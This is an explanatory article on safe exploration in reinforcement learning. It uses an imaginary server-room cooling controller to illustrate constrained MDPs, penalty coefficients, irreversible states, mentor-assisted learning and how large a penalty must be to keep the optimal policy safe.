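# Safe exploration in deployed reinforcement learning: constraints, penalties and how to set them

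## What are exploration, constraints and penalties in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers use it when judging a result is easier than writing down the steps to reach it. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the trials harmless. A program may have to try an action to learn what it does, and when the program runs real equipment, or deals with real people or money, some trials do damage. Constraints and penalties are two ways to account for that damage in the problem the program solves.

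### The basic vocabulary

An example is a controller that learns to cool an office building with a server room in the basement. The building and its figures are imaginary, but operators have put learning controllers in charge of real cooling plants. Every five minutes the controller reads the *state*, which consists of the indoor temperatures, the weather, the time of day and the number of people in the building. It then picks an *action*, one of ten chiller settings from "off" to "full", and receives a *reward*. The reward is the negative of the sum of the electricity bill for the interval and an amount for each complaint from the offices, so intervals with low bills and few complaints score highest. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, and learning means changing it.

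A single reward is a poor guide, because cooling has delayed effects: chilling the building at six in the morning costs money at once and pays off at two in the afternoon. So the learner maximises the *return*, the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 after 15 steps counts as 0.86 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and after 17 steps as 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the controller would never cool the building ahead of time. At five minutes a step, a euro saved eight hours from now is worth 38 cents with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 91 cents with $\gamma = 0.999$. That difference could easily decide whether cooling early looks worthwhile.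 When runs have a fixed length, such as one day, designers can leave the discount out.

The same policy earns different returns on different days because the weather and the tenants vary. The learner therefore aims for the highest *expected* return, written $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

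### Why a learner has to explore

At first the controller has no estimate of what each setting costs. Suppose it tries setting 4 on a mild day and setting 6 on the hottest day of the year. Setting 6 looks expensive, though the heat may be the reason. A *greedy* controller, which always takes the action with the best estimate so far, goes back to setting 4 and can stay there for years, never collecting the second reading of setting 6 that would correct the first. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives the everyday example of a shopper who always takes the same route to the supermarket and so never finds a quicker one, if there is one. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that a learner that explores too little may never find any reward to learn from, and that one that commits too strongly to the first rewards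 it finds may settle early on an inferior policy.

*Exploration* means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest recipe is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule: take the best-looking action most of the time, and with a small probability $\epsilon$ take a random one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one step in ten is a random trial. (Some versions draw the random action from all the actions, the best-looking one included, so that with two actions the favourite gets 95% and the other 5%.)

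The other common recipe is to sample every action from a probability distribution that favours the better-looking ones. In the Boltzmann version, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\hat{R}(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\hat{R}(s,a')/\tau)}$$

where $\hat{R}(s,a)$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how evenly the choices spread. Murphy compares the two recipes on pairs of actions, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$:

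| Estimated rewards of the two actions | $\epsilon$-greedy | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 9.00 | 5% and 95% | 0% and 100% |
| 4.00 and 6.00 | 5% and 95% | 12% and 88% |
| 4.90 and 5.10 | 5% and 95% | 45% and 55% |

The $\epsilon$-greedy rule tries an action with a very low estimated value as often as one estimated to be almost as good as the best, while Boltzmann sampling mostly tries actions whose estimates are close to the best. Many learners that adjust a policy directly explore in a similar way, by sampling from the current policy. For a robot's motors, this usually means adding random noise to each command.

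Neither recipe accounts for danger. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ is spread evenly over ten chiller settings, each setting has at least a 1% chance of being chosen at every step. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the controller will pick "off" about three times a day, even during heatwaves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that common exploration rules either act at random or treat the unknown as promising, so they make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. The paper adds that a more coherent exploration strategy could do more harm than random noise, because it can pursue a bad plan over many steps.

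Boltzmann sampling chooses settings with low estimated values less often, but it avoids harmful settings only once the learner has those estimates, and only if the reward includes a penalty for the harm. In this building, the reward includes no penalty for the servers heating up, so at three in the morning, when nobody is upstairs to complain, "off" scores higher than any other setting.

### Costs, limits and penalties

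The designer first has to define an *unsafe state*, which here is any interval in which the server room is above 32°C. The *cost* is a number, kept separate from the reward, that records how much unsafe behaviour occurred. Here, $c_t = 1$ for an unsafe interval and $c_t = 0$ otherwise. "Cost" is the standard term, although the electricity bill is part of the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) used the same on-off form in experiments with simulated robots.

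Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy over a day. The *cost limit* $d$ is the largest value of $J_c(\pi)$ that the designer will allow, say five hot intervals a day. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a cost and a limit on that cost. It can have several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for the server room and one for how often the compressors restart.

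The penalised problem has no limit in it:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi).$$

The *penalty coefficient* $\lambda$ is the amount of return subtracted for each unit of cost. The designer replaces each reward $r_t$ with $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and runs an ordinary learning algorithm. Because the cost here is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, this adds a fixed *unsafe-state penalty* $P = -\lambda$ to the reward for each hot interval.

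Suppose the controller could end up with one of three policies.

| Policy | Return per day (euros) | Hot intervals per day | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −500 | 1 | −502 | −505 | −520 |
| Middling | −460 | 4 | −468 | −480 | −540 |
| Aggressive | −400 | 20 | −440 | −500 | −800 |

A limit of five rules out the aggressive policy, however much it saves, and the middling policy has the highest return of those that remain. With a penalty, the best policy is the aggressive one at $\lambda = 2$, the middling one at $\lambda = 5$ and the cautious one at $\lambda = 20$. In the constrained problem, the designer sets the amount of harm, and the solution determines the exchange rate between euros and hot intervals. With a penalty, the designer sets that rate instead, and the amount of harm depends on it.

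A penalty also counts every hot interval against a policy, whereas a constraint gives no credit for staying well below the limit, so under the constraint the middling policy beats the cautious one despite having four times as many hot intervals. Ray and colleagues consider the constraint's behaviour natural for safety because, they argue, most requirements have a point past which reducing the constrained quantity further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That seems right for a warm server room but less so for injuries.

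The two problems are still closely related. When an algorithm derives $\lambda$ from a constraint, $\lambda$ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Bista (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning* as a learned price of violating the constraint.

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average. A controller that keeps the servers cool for 59 days and leaves them hot for all of the sixtieth averages 4.8 hot intervals a day, which is within the limit of five, but that one day may well destroy many of the servers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, cautions that the constrained methods it reviews do not guarantee safety on each individual run, and that estimation errors can push even the average over the limit. Discounting the cost also gives late violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hot interval eight hours into the day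 counts only 0.38 times as much as one at the start.

Ray and colleagues mention three stricter forms of constraint, which limit the probability of a very bad total, the average over the worst fraction of runs, or the expected cost in each state separately. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a learning algorithm for hard safety requirements, sets the limit to zero. Since cost is never negative, an average of zero requires every day's cost to be zero, including the sixtieth. *SB-TRPO* also criticises positive limits, such as the 25 common on one benchmark, for mixing up what the designer wants with a setting of the algorithm.

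### Safe at the end, or safe along the way

Researchers use the term "safe reinforcement learning" for at least three goals, and a result about one can be mistaken for a result about another.

The least demanding goal is a safe final policy, where the designer counts hot intervals only after learning has finished. *SB-TRPO* explicitly adopts this goal. It assumes training happens in simulation or in a controlled environment that keeps violations contained, and it puts safe exploration outside its scope.

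*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has a theorem about the final policy too, for a learner that interacts with its environment as it goes. Its algorithm returns a policy with zero violation, meaning that the policy's expected cost respects the limit, and with a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible (this $\varepsilon$ is an error margin and has nothing to do with random actions). Up to logarithmic factors, the number of learning episodes it needs is of order

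$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where $\zeta$ measures how much room the limit leaves. Halve that room and the number of episodes quadruples. In a live building each of those episodes would be a day with real servers in the basement, and a promise about the policy at the end does not cover them.

A more demanding goal is to have few violations during learning, counted from the first day. The constrained Markov decision process defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, gives no method for measuring or achieving acceptable behaviour while the policy is still changing. They therefore added a measure called the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps.

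Suppose the cooling controller causes 40 hot intervals a day for its first 20 days and two a day for the next 80. Its final policy is well within the limit of five a day. But its cost rate over the whole run is 960 hot intervals in 28,800 steps, or 0.033, which is 9.6 a day and nearly twice the limit. The measure's inventors list its weaknesses. A terrible start can have little effect on the rate if the run is very long, and a run that swings between extremes can score the same as a steady one.

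The most demanding goal is to have no violations at all during learning. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods for a safe final policy often need very little prior knowledge, while methods for safety during training typically rest on strong assumptions, such as known or stable dynamics or a controller that is already safe. In the basement example, an untrained controller has no data showing that "off" overheats the servers until it happens, so somebody has to supply that knowledge in advance, perhaps as a thermal model of the room or an old thermostat that can take over.

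### How the problem got its name and its standard form

Research on dangerous exploration is older than the current field of AI safety. Papers on it go back at least to 2008, and the standard reference for constrained Markov decision processes is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in a list of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, along with side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and changes between training and use. They judged it arguably the most studied of the five. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

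They also explained why engineers had often managed without a general solution. A designer can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when the dangers are few and known, but for a system that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures may be too long to write down. They sketched several approaches, including learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, staying within a region known to be recoverable, and asking a human first, but did not choose a common mathematical form.

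Three years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, as safety engineers already do. They objected to a fixed penalty because nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement, and because a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not account for harm during training. They also rejected defining safety as never entering a state from which the system cannot return, since that rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

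Critics fairly objected that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward does. The paper replies that a program can learn costs from human data, as it can learn rewards, and conjectures that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from one task to the next.

At the time, this was a proposed standard. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym*, the test environments released with the paper, said that researchers had not yet agreed on the right formalism. By October 2026, *Physical AI* was presenting the constrained Markov decision process as the basic form of constrained learning. It also stressed that physical systems still need protection at run time, because a policy trained under constraints may still propose an unsafe action.

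## How does exploring in a live system differ from exploring in a simulator?

A simulator is a program that imitates the system in which a policy will eventually run. A cooling controller can overheat simulated servers a million times, and the only expense is computing. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish agents that learn in a virtual environment before deployment from agents that learn on the real system while it is operating. Only the latter have to explore safely.

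*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of simulator training at its best, an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then froze the policy, so it did not learn during the races. Gran Turismo is itself a simulator, so the agent could practise on a very close copy of the task, and little apart from the opponents changed between races. Office buildings and hospitals are harder to simulate closely, and their conditions change more.

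### What changes when the system is live

The obvious difference is that errors have real costs. Suppose a live system makes 100,000 decisions a day, takes 1% of them at random, and does harm with one random action in 200. The expected number of harmful actions is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{200} = 5 \text{ a day},$$

or about 1,800 a year. If the harms are independent of one another, fewer than one day in a hundred passes without any. The designer can cut the random share to 0.1%, which brings the figure down to one harm every two days, but the learner then needs ten times as long to collect the same number of trials. A million random trials do about 5,000 harms at either speed. To get that number down, the designer has to change which actions the learner tries.

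A live system also can't be reset. A simulator can run the same hot afternoon twice, once with the chiller on setting 4 and once on setting 6, so that only the setting differs. A real controller gets each afternoon only once. If it lets the server room reach 40°C, its next decision starts from 40°C, and it spends the following hours collecting data about recovery instead of the settings being compared.

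Data also arrive more slowly in a live system. If the controller makes one decision every five minutes, it makes 105,120 a year, which a simulator running 10,000 steps a second can complete in about ten seconds. Systems that deal with people can have far less data. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send notifications, where the number of interactions with each person limits exploration and a badly timed series of messages may lead someone to remove the app, after which the learner gets no more data from them.

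The building also changes over time as new tenants move in, the compressors wear, and a server upgrade doubles the heat in the basement. Gazi and colleagues point out that digital health technology and its users change within a few years, so even a large dataset from an earlier deployment may fit the next one poorly. The learner's old data become outdated in the same way, and if it explored heavily for a month and then stopped, it would miss the next change. It therefore has to keep exploring, which means some harm from exploration continues.

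In a live system, feedback can be late or missing. Simulators usually return the reward at once, but a real disk that overheats in June may not fail until September. If the harms in the calculation above take 30 days to detect, about 150 will have occurred by the time the first is detected, and the learner has to work out which of three million decisions caused them. The learner also never directly observes what the actions it didn't take would have done. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the learner observes whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. An action with a 2% chance of ruining the servers usually leaves the same record as a safe one.

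Finally, the people affected did not choose the experiment. Unlike volunteers in a clinical trial, who agree to random treatment, the tenants upstairs agreed only to rent an office. A designer who takes this lack of consent seriously will never let the learner try some actions, which leaves permanent gaps in the data. Tenants who dislike the actions it does try may leave, and the learner then adapts to the tenants who tolerate them.

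### Why a good simulator does not settle the matter

Training in a simulator first is still sensible, since a policy that has learned the basics there has less to try out in the building. But a simulator never matches the building exactly. If the simulated server room warms by one degree per interval with the chiller off and the real one by two, a policy that switches the chiller off at 26°C for four intervals lets the room reach a harmless 30°C in simulation but 34°C in reality, two degrees over the limit. Yang and colleagues write that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and vehicles, because the physics is complex and data on specific tasks are scarce. A policy that starts in a simulator and continues learning on the real system therefore still faces uncertainty outside the region known to be safe.

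Optimisation makes modelling errors worse. A learner keeps the policy that scores highest, and a high score can come from a good policy or from a mistake in the simulator. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies are equally good in the real building, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of €10 a day. The top-scoring policy will look about €32 a day better than it is. In practice, the simulator might treat the server room as a single well-mixed volume of air. The learner can then settle on a schedule that holds the average at 31°C while the racks in the far corner are at 38°C. More training on the same simulator only fits the policy more closely to the flaw.

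A simulator also leaves out dangers that its builders did not foresee. The simulated basement won't include a cleaner who parks a trolley against the air intake unless someone thought to add one. Historical records help only with dangers that have already occurred in them. A fault that strikes once in 10,000 trips has about a three in four chance of being absent from a log of 3,000 trips. People are harder to simulate than air, and they make up much of the environment for a system such as a coding assistant.

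### States with no way back

So some exploration has to happen live, where being unable to reset the system matters most. The controller can usually cool the room again after a bad hour, but it cannot restore a burnt-out server. The loss of the server is an example of an *irreversible state*, one from which no later actions can return the system to where it was.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes such states away. The usual assumption is a reachability condition: for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, some policy gets the system from $s$ to $s'$ with probability 1,

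$$\forall s, s' \;\; \exists \pi : \;\; \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{reach } s' \mid \text{start in } s) = 1.$$

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment with this property *ergodic*, meaning informally that every mistake can eventually be forgiven. (Some textbooks reserve the word for a stricter condition, in which the system keeps revisiting every state under any fixed policy.) In such an environment, an algorithm can favour states it has rarely visited, because it can always come back. The other common assumption is that the environment restarts after each episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most known methods with performance guarantees therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

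*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) gives an example of how an irreversible state can change which choice is better. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Over 23 or more planned trips, even the expected total is higher on the safe route.

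Points per trip are misleading partly because they leave out the deliveries a destroyed robot will never make. A return that includes future trips corrects this if the discounting is not too steep. With a discount factor $\gamma$ applied once per trip, the safe route has the higher return only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.92. But the robot can't make this comparison without an estimate of the danger. A simulator can provide one after a few hundred simulated robots are wrecked, whereas a single live robot records only safe trips through the crowd until the one that destroys it.

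### Exploring only where return is possible

A beginner with a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough to cut the power safely at any time. Moldovan and Abbeel, who use this example, built an algorithm on the same principle. It restricts the learner to policies that will probably leave it able to return to its starting state, because it does not assume that every state can be reached from every other.

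It starts with a *belief* $\beta$, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. It has a home state $s_0$, and at some random time $T$ an operator may recall it. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\!\left[\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0 \mid \text{start in } S_T)\right] \ge \delta,$$

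where $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall. With $\delta = 0.98$, the system gets home from wherever the recall finds it with a probability of at least 98%. The same return policy has to serve for every version of the environment in the belief. If the way back leads either through the upper door or through the lower one, and the learner cannot tell which, the certainty that a way back exists is not worth much.

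A planner that averages its belief into one typical environment can miss the risk of getting permanently stuck. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average environment, the door opens on half of all attempts, so the planner predicts that repeated pushing will eventually work, but there is a 50% chance that the door will never open. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a version of this for current planners that learn to predict the average next state. The proof constructs two environments with identical average predictions, in one of which a crossing ends in an irreversible state with probability $p$. A planner that uses only the averages must act the same way in both. If a successful crossing takes $T$ steps, more than the planner looks ahead, and an episode lasts $L$ steps, the planner loses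 at least $\lfloor p(L-T)/2 \rfloor$ steps in total across the two environments. For $p = 0.5$, $T = 20$ and $L = 100$, that is 20 steps.

Exact planning over the whole belief is also intractable. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. They therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. The planner uses the average environment, but for each move it subtracts a correction that grows with the uncertainty about that move's result. The correction is zero when the result is known. If the belief gives an 80% chance that a move always works and a 20% chance that it never does, the correction lowers the estimated chance of return by 0.32. The planner first finds the best way home from each state, which is an ordinary Markov decision process. It then looks for the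 most informative exploration that keeps the corrected chance of return above $\delta$, which is a constrained Markov decision process. After every step it updates the belief and plans again.

One experiment on safe exploration used a simulated Mars rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of terrain, mapped from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score was the reduction in the entropy of the height map, which measures how much the rover had reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

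| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| 0 (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 |

Ordinary exploration learned the least, because the rover soon drove into a crater and got stuck. A planner with $\delta = 0.98$ that used the uncorrected average did no better. So a safety constraint can increase how much the learner finds out when there is no reset. Among the cautious settings, a stricter constraint still reduced learning. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.98 to 0.70 yielded nearly five times as much information, but few mission planners would accept a 30% risk of losing the rover in exchange.

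Being able to return is also a narrow definition of safety. A controller that overheats the servers every night and cools them every morning meets it as long as no server burns out. The rover also owed much of its success to the orbital map. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a successor method that gives similar guarantees of return with less computation, but it too needs a set of known safe starting points, and it assumes that the result of each action is certain. Starting from those points, it uses a statistical model to extrapolate from places it has visited to places it has not. Yang and colleagues argue that some such assumption of continuity is unavoidable, because a learner confined to a safe region can enlarge it only if data from inside the region carry information about what lies outside.

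### Why trying everything ends in disaster

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee a good result when mistakes are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one button leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot find out which button is which without pressing one.

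One could lower the standard and ask only that the agent *eventually* do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard, since nothing it could do from there would be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this much weaker demand is ruinous in a dangerous world. Their assumptions are these:

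- The agent has to cope with every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. This includes environments with traps, environments that change over time, and environments that depend on the whole of the past. Nothing restarts.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. The *value* $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.
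- The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every one of those environments, the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own value, $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$, goes to zero with probability 1 as time $t$ grows.
- The true environment $\mu$ contains no heaven, meaning that with probability 1 the value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1: $\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \neq 1$.

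Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if there is a recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often and from which a computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it eventually has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself.

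The proof rests on the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose the agent tries some course of action 50 times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the 51st try and gives the maximum reward forever after it. A program can compute this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too, and it has seen nothing that distinguishes the two. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot keep passing up the maximum reward in the second environment, so it must try again in both. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent tries everything infinitely often, including the course of action that destroys it with probability $\varepsilon$. Its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

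Cohen and colleagues also consider a weaker agent, for which only the running average of the gap goes to zero. For this agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The theorem concerns agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, which a cooling controller doesn't need to do, and it gives no estimate of when failure will come. But a controller that never stops exploring at random will eventually fail too, for a simpler reason. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ spread over ten settings, the chance of three "off" settings in a row is at least one in a million at each step. If three in a row would ruin the servers, random exploration will ruin them about once in ten years, or sooner. Across a thousand such buildings, that is roughly one failure every three or four days.

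Cohen and colleagues discuss avoiding this problem by giving up on asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments and maximises expected return, may at some point calculate that further exploration is not worth the risk, and stop. They consider this reasonable, and one of them recalls never testing his childhood idea that he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough.

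An agent that relies on its prior beliefs needs good ones. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes tests with a choice of two actions, where the high-reward action can be a trap. Bayesian agents that started with the badly mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe repeatedly chose the trap. An alternative agent prepares for the worst case across a range of beliefs, and this caution gave it much lower reward when the world was fairly safe.

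### Asking a mentor

An agent can also get the missing knowledge from someone who already has it. Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it hands control to a mentor and watches. They proved that the probability of handing over goes to zero and that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. In a small grid world with traps, averaged over 20 runs, it handed over control on about 7% of steps and outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into the traps. It also outperformed its mentor, who knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Despite these guarantees, Mentee can still walk into a trap while acting on mistaken beliefs.

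A guarantee that the probability of asking for help goes to zero offers little protection if one mistake can be catastrophic. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues modeled this problem by giving each decision some probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplying these probabilities over all $T$ decisions. If each action is 99.99% safe, the probability of taking 100,000 of them without a catastrophe is about 0.005%. They therefore require the *total* extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, with the share of decisions on which it asks for help going to zero.

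In general, avoiding catastrophe conflicts with asking a mentor for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. Their proof divides the possible situations into far more sections than the agent has questions, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong a constant fraction of the time. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but over enough decisions these risks make catastrophe almost certain.

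Both aims become achievable if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class must be finite on one of two standard measures of complexity. For one of these measures, the situations must also not cluster too tightly. The proof also requires *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, what to do at 34.0°C outside is a good guide to what to do at 34.1°C. The algorithm mostly follows its current estimate of the mentor's policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it always asks before taking an action that the mentor has not recommended in a similar enough situation. Wrong actions are then rare, and each is only slightly worse than the mentor's choice.

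The 2024 result covered only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with irreversible states, infinitely many possible situations and no resets. Its standard is stricter about traps than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and made better choices, so an agent that enters a trap does not count as optimal just for doing the best it can there.

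How often the agent has to ask depends on $n$, the number of quantities that describe a situation. The proven limit on the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the earlier paper and as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the later one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions would need help this often:

| Quantities describing a situation (n) | Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 |
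|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are growth rates of worst-case bounds, so a real system might ask for help much less often. But the share of decisions it refers falls very slowly under these bounds. With ten quantities, which is modest for a building, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would by this measure still refer 45% of them over its first year. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions.

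Mentors are scarce as well. Even at 5%, the system in this example would ask someone 5,000 questions a day. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore study an agent that has no mentor but may abstain. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. They assume that the agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and that similar situations have similar results. If the agent acts only when the situation is familiar enough and its data do not already show that acting does harm, its average shortfall compared with ideal choices goes to zero, as long as the situations keep coming from the same distribution.

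An agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. If every situation is far from familiar, it has no safe way to begin learning, and Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can then guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks to zero. The model also assumes that the agent can do nothing without causing harm. In the basement, switching the chiller off is itself the dangerous action, so the controller would need a fallback policy, such as the old thermostat.

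## How large must a penalty be before the best policy is a safe one?

Each penalty coefficient in the cooling example set an exchange rate between money and harm. But there are some harms a designer wouldn't accept for any amount of money. For example, no saving on electricity should justify burning out the servers. A penalty can prevent such trades if it is larger than anything the learner could gain by incurring it. In a sufficiently predictable system, a short calculation gives a large enough penalty.

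### Comparing the best unsafe return with the worst safe one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calculates the required penalty for a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result. The designer lists the unsafe states. A system that enters one stays there forever and receives a reward of $-P$ at every step, whatever it does. ($P$ is now the size of the penalty, a positive number.) All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

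Some states are not on the list but lead to a listed state whatever the agent does. For example, a car may be moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues call such states *irrecoverable*, and they count an action as unsafe if it leads to a listed state or an irrecoverable one. The designer doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable states, but the calculation assumes that an unsafe action leads to a listed state within $H$ steps.

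At best, a learner that takes an unsafe action collects $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-P$ forever. Its return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - P\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the system can stay safe forever. At worst it earns $r_{\min}$ at every step, for a return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is large enough if the best unsafe return is lower than the worst safe one, which rearranges to

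$$P > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

When the penalty exceeds this threshold, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe action in the same state. A policy that is optimal for the penalised rewards therefore never takes an unsafe action if it starts in a safe state.

With rewards from 0 to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, $P$ must exceed 0.106 per step. Once the learner enters the unsafe state, it incurs this penalty at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of $P/(1-\gamma) = 10.6$ on entry. If entry is ten steps away, that penalty is discounted to 9.6, which equals the most discounted reward the learner can collect in those ten steps.

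| Steps until disaster (H) | P per step, γ = 0.99 | As a lump sum | P per step, γ = 0.999 | As a lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 0.010 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 0.105 | 105 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 0.65 | 649 |

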